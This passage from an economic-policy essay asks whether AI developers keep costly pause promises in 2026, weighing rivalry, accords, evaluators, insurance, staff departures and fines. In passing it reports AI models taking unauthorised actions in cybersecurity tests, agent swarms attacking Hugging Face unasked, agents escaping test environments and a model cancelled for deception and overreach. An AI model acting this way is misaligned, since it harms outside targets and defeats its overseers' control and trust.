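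Under the earlier assumptions about the cost of a delay, and if no customers left, the cancellation cost OpenAI about $280 million to $770 million. The cancellation may help explain why OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat that autumn. But revenue didn't pick up in the two weeks after GPT-6.2 came out either, so it is far from certain that GPT-6.1 would have brought in much more.

### Anthropic's pauses without a general promise

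Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from April to June 2026, after it had already dropped its general promise to pause. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the safer version it released in June. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April without waiting for Anthropic.

Anthropic paused some work again after its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier training environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. By September 1 it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some of those environments remained out of use pending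 a manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in April. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security goals before returning to its previous work. Over time, customers may notice the effect of this kind of move as a rival's product improving faster, rather than as a delayed model.

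These pauses weaken the case that frameworks cause restraint. Anthropic no longer had a general promise to pause, yet it behaved much like OpenAI, which still had one. Both companies withheld a model because of the model's abilities, which in OpenAI's case was Astra. Anthropic's policy may still have mattered indirectly, for example by giving it the staff and tests needed to recognise the danger. But a company can pause without having promised to if its managers are worried enough.

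Anthropic's pause on general releases, which began on November 30, could become the most expensive case, but it is too recent to judge. The company had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, so it could more easily afford to wait than most companies.

### Did these pauses put costly promises to a hard test?

The next table compares the main cases.

| Case | What prompted it | Did a written promise require it? | How long it lasted | What rivals were doing |
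|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, April | The model's abilities | Not clearly | About two months | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro |
| OpenAI paused some training, July–August | The Hugging Face attack | Probably not | Two weeks | Anthropic paused some training |
| Anthropic paused some training, July–August | Unauthorised actions by its models | Not clearly | Several weeks, longer for some work | OpenAI paused some training |
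| OpenAI delayed Astra, August | Hacking tests | Yes, at least in part | At most 27 days from the announcement | Anthropic paused some training |
| OpenAI paused training, September | Unauthorised actions by its models | Not clearly | About six days from the announcement | Anthropic had resumed most training |
| OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and overreach in tests | Not clearly | Replacement came 17–47 days after the planned release | Rivals kept selling competing models |
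| Anthropic paused general releases, November | Its safety work needed to catch up | Not clearly | Too early to say | OpenAI had just released GPT-6.2 |

The delay to Astra is the best evidence that a company will keep a promise that hurts its business. OpenAI had less revenue than Anthropic and was losing more than $10 billion a quarter. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI's pace of releases had fallen behind that of its rivals and of companies that publish their models' weights. Even so, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the threshold rather than wait for more evidence, and it accepted a delay without first removing the promise from its framework.

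However, the promise was unusually easy to keep under the condition C + L ≤ P, and a company that cared only about profit might have kept it too. Much of C was security work that OpenAI needed anyway after losing control of its own models. L was small because the delay was short and OpenAI's closest rival had slowed down too. On the assumptions used for GPT-6.1, a 27-day delay cost at most about $440 million, or roughly 4% of a quarter's revenue, if no customers left. P was high because reporters and lawmakers were watching OpenAI closely, and it was reportedly preparing to go public.

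OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training without coordinating, and each disclosed its pause only after most of the work had resumed. OpenAI was lucky that Anthropic had slowed down, because OpenAI would have faced a harder decision if Anthropic had released a much stronger model in mid-August.

OpenAI was also close to the lead, if not clearly ahead. It said at launch that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A developer with one of the best models can lose a month and still have something customers want. A developer already six months behind might fear that losing another month would leave it unable to compete, although it would also be less likely to have a model dangerous enough for the promise to apply.

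The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that the pauses may not mean very much, because GPT-6.1 already existed when Astra came out and OpenAI could do most of the training for such a model within a week. If that is right, a company can make up for a two-week pause soon after it ends, particularly if the rest of its research has continued. The pause would then set the company back less, but it would also give the public only a little more time to prepare. A pause can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix something, as OpenAI did in September when its agents found ways out of their test environments.

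Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. But he wanted pacing to be "predictable" and "verifiable" across the leading companies instead of ad hoc. The September pause supports his point, since the public didn't learn that training had restarted until long afterward.

These cases come from two companies within about eight months, and several followed the same few incidents. They disprove the most cynical version of the prediction, that a competing developer will never hold back a strong model. They can't show how long a company would wait while a rival pulled ahead, because no company had to wait long. The public record may also make developers look more careful than they are, since a company that reached a threshold and carried on would have little reason to disclose it. A harder test of restraint would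 be whether a company trailing its rivals would stop for several months because of a test result alone, without a scandal.

OpenAI may find it harder to halt over a model's ability to do AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A model would reach the Critical threshold if it could do AI research better than human scientists, or if it sustained progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. The framework again requires a halt at that threshold, but a delay would set OpenAI back far more than it did with Astra, because rivals whose research was also speeding up would pull ahead faster.

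## How joint pledges, customers, employees and law change the balance

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, but most of it resumed within weeks. A company would find a longer pause easier to keep if it lost less by pausing or more by breaking its promise. Rivals could slow down together, customers and insurers could reward safety, staff could quit, and governments could impose fines. A joint slowdown would probably help most, because it would reduce L, the loss from falling behind. So far, the companies have jointly promised only better oversight. State fines are tiny compared with the revenue at stake. Employees have had a more visible effect than customers.

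### The call for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had worked together against targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

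He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he didn't propose a halt. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, including offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress. They would need their governments' support, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements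 with authoritarian ones.

The first step takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it needn't slow anyone down. Only the other two would directly reduce L, and Anthropic can't take either alone.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within nine hours, although Hassabis said the details still needed work. According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suited them.

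That was a fair challenge, and the two companies have partly met it. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators and didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. OpenAI paused some training later that month, and Anthropic paused its general releases at the end of November. But each company acted alone and chose its own terms. In November Amodei called Anthropic's voluntary measures first steps, which the company hoped to formalise over time.

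Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A joint slowdown can benefit the leader. If one company is three months ahead and all companies halve their speed, the nearest rival needs six months to match the leader's current model, so the leader can sell the best product for twice as long. This doesn't explain Musk's support, since his company wasn't in the lead, but he gave up very little by posting on social media.

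### The lead over China

Even if every American developer agreed to slow down, Chinese developers might not. Amodei accepts that this limits how much democratic countries can slow down. He argues that if their companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them and create a serious national security risk.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, which gives a rough limit on how much time American developers could gain by slowing down without falling behind. If they stopped completely and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the lead would last seven months. If they worked at half speed, it would last 14 months, but they would make seven months of normal progress in that time. Either way, they would gain about seven months for safety research, less than the year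 or two Amodei hopes for.

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls in place while it negotiates. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that America has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

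So competition with China is a reason to limit a slowdown, but not to rule one out. A longer slowdown would need an agreement with China, and Amodei ranks the options by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

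The two governments have taken only a small step. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. Trump said he hadn't wanted to do more "because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### What the White House Accord asks of its signatories

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. The table adds a rough judgement of what each layer would cost a frontier developer.

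| Promise | Main cost | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from hacking other systems | Running cost | Potentially large, since OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that staff fix any problems | Running cost | Moderate, mostly skilled staff |
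| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Disclosure, staff time | Moderate, but higher if trade secrets could leak |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of these teams | Directors' time | Small |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

Only the first promise is likely to be expensive, and each company decides how much monitoring is enough. A developer could claim to have "robust internal controls" whether it monitored every action its models take or only a small sample. None of the four promises requires a company to delay a model, so a company that carefully followed all of them could keep developing AI as fast as before, unless its auditors found a problem that its managers felt they had to fix first.

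The accord also creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

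The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called it a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts this with Sacks's statement that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

The timing fits the theory that firms volunteer to forestall a law. Members of Congress had been demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced systems. Four layers of auditing would burden the companies much less than a ban. But the threat of strict federal law was already fairly weak because Trump opposed new restrictions and Congress was deadlocked, so the companies may not have needed to offer much.

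### What an evaluator inside the company can do

Anthropic began to carry out the promise on outside evaluation in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR now had access like an employee's and would publish its assessments, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The White House's SI Force wants frontier developers, including the other signatories, to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

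METR's first results under this arrangement show how competition limits openness. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

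This concern is reasonable and would apply to any developer with good methods to protect. As a result, the public has to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the reasons for it, although METR could again disclose whether the redactions mattered.

But an evaluator may not need to publish much to make a joint pause easier to keep. In the example of Aster and Birch, each company would pause if it could find out within two weeks whether the other had resumed. An evaluator with staff in both companies could tell Aster that Birch was still paused without revealing anything about Birch's methods. That report would make a conditional promise to pause far more credible than a press release from Birch would.

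The evaluators would need to be hard to remove, though. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, and a company that can end such an arrangement at will could do so just before breaking a promise. Its rivals would get a useful warning when the evaluators left, but they wouldn't know how much work the company had already done in secret.

### Whether customers and insurers reward safety

Amodei believes good practices can spread through the market. He says that when a customer chooses Anthropic because of a safety measure, rivals sometimes become more interested in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar point at the White House, saying that "safety is how trust is earned". Both men sell products that benefit from this belief, and neither offered figures.

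The companies' sales offer little evidence that customers reward safety. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and its revenue still grew by almost 50% that quarter. OpenAI also cut prices and released new products over the same period, so some customers could have left because of the attack without lowering total sales. But clearly too few left to frighten a rival into safer behavior. Anthropic earns more than OpenAI and has a stronger reputation for caution, but it also sells a popular coding tool, and nobody has separated the effect of its reputation on revenue from the effect of the tool.

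Customers have more reason to pay for safety measures that protect them. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records or invent transactions, because the bank itself would suffer. It gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a weapon. Customers can therefore make a promise about reliability profitable, but they are unlikely to pay for a three-month pause that mainly protects other people.

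Insurers could in principle fill some of this gap, because they lose money when a developer they cover harms others. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion, and there is a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer has to charge at least $20 million a year to cover its expected losses. If a new safeguard halves the chance of a claim, the insurer can charge $10 million less. That saving would more than pay for a classifier guard costing $8 million a year, but would cover less than a twentieth of the $230 million cost of the two-week delay.

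To offer such a discount, the insurer would have to know how much the safeguard reduced the risk, and there have been few serious AI accidents to base an estimate on. No frontier developer seems to have disclosed such a discount. Insurance also works worst for the largest disasters. Anthropic's prospectus warns that an incident could do more harm than the whole industry could cover. In that case, the price of a policy would reflect only the part that insurers would have to pay.

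Insurance matters only if someone can make the developer pay for the harm, and the courts have not settled when that is possible. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball, and the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. If they win, every developer will have to count more of the harm to outsiders as its own cost, which would lower the net cost of preventing that harm. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want any new AI law to leave this kind of liability intact, but they say liability isn't enough by itself. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns.

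### Resignations, warnings and dismissals

Developers compete hard for researchers, so a company that breaks its word may lose people it can't easily replace. If a broken promise drove away 20 senior researchers, for example, and replacing each one cost $10 million, the company would pay $200 million, nearly as much as the cost of the two-week delay.

Amodei says recruiting can spread a practice from one company to another. When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of a certain policy, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the policy. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whichever policy they think it values, which could give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits.

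Resignations can also draw public attention. In early September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). The chief executives' calls for a slowdown came within days. His resignation may have affected their timing, although Amodei's essay gives other reasons. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

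Employees who stay can act together, as more than 1,100 did in the summer's letter asking for a way to slow development. A company can easily replace one person who complains, but it can't dismiss hundreds of its researchers without stopping its own work.

Warnings inside a company are easier to ignore. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to company emails described by the newspaper, the executives had asked for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. The staff couldn't make the company face consequences for ignoring them until the attack had harmed Hugging Face.

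On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

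Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company needs rules about confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them like anyone else. But the three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the harm extends beyond the loss of three jobs to outside evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look.

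The day before OpenAI's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging people who care about safety to leave the frontier companies. Many of them leaving together could do the companies a lot of harm, but if they left one at a time, each departure would make the next promise a little easier to break, because fewer people would be left to object.

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

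California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's voluntary framework enforceable in court, although each developer still chooses its own thresholds. The law also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, which makes retaliation riskier for the company.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show they are doing so by following a code of practice, under which each company writes its own safety framework and gives it to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

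The maximum fines differ enormously.

| Law | Maximum fine | For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% of revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.002% or 0.006% of revenue |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion, if revenue was the same the year before |

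Under the earlier assumptions about the cost of a delay, the hypothetical developer loses about $16 million for each day it holds back a new model. California's maximum fine equals about an hour and a half of those losses. A company that cared only about the fine would therefore pay it and release the model.

The maximum European fine, $1.5 billion, is large enough to matter because it equals the cost of a three-month delay in which no customers leave. If regulators had a one-in-five chance of discovering the violation and imposing the full amount, the expected fine would be $300 million, which is more than the cost of a two-week delay but less than that of a three-month one. The maximum is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind a growing company's current revenue. If the same developer had earned only $15 billion the year before, the maximum would fall to $450 million.

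A company that breaks one of these laws can lose more than the fine. A lawsuit by a state's attorney general would expose internal documents, frighten some investors and give private plaintiffs useful evidence. For a publicly traded company, as Anthropic now is, that could cost far more than $1 million. State laws may therefore work mainly by making broken promises public, much as scrutiny seems to have influenced the largest polluters in the 33/50 program.

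The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also examining what developers have told the public. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Because the FTC can act against deceptive practices, a company that advertises a safety policy it doesn't follow could face legal action.

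### Why enforcement can shrink the promises

If a company can be punished only for breaking promises it chose to make, its safest response is to promise less. A lawyer reviewing a framework before publication would prefer "we may consider delaying the release" to "we will delay the release", because hardly anyone could prove that the company had failed to consider it. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to miss a commitment can therefore rewrite the commitment before breaking it.

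Companies can limit this risk by keeping legal duties and more ambitious practices in separate documents, as OpenAI does. This could help safety if it lets the company keep ambitious goals that its lawyers would otherwise delete. But it also leaves some of the most demanding promises, including the one to halt at the Critical threshold, in the document for voluntary commitments.

It is hard to show that the law has caused any company to weaken a promise. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and competition alone could explain the change. Companies had also been loosening some promises before the law existed.

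Lawmakers could avoid the problem by deciding what every developer must do. In November Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wants states to be free to add stricter rules. Under such a law, a developer couldn't reduce its duties by editing a document, and it would lose less by being careful because its American rivals would have to be careful too. The proposal would also suit Anthropic, which already does some of these things and would like its competitors to bear the same costs. DuPont had a similar interest when it promised to give up chlorofluorocarbons, and the rule that followed still helped protect the ozone layer.
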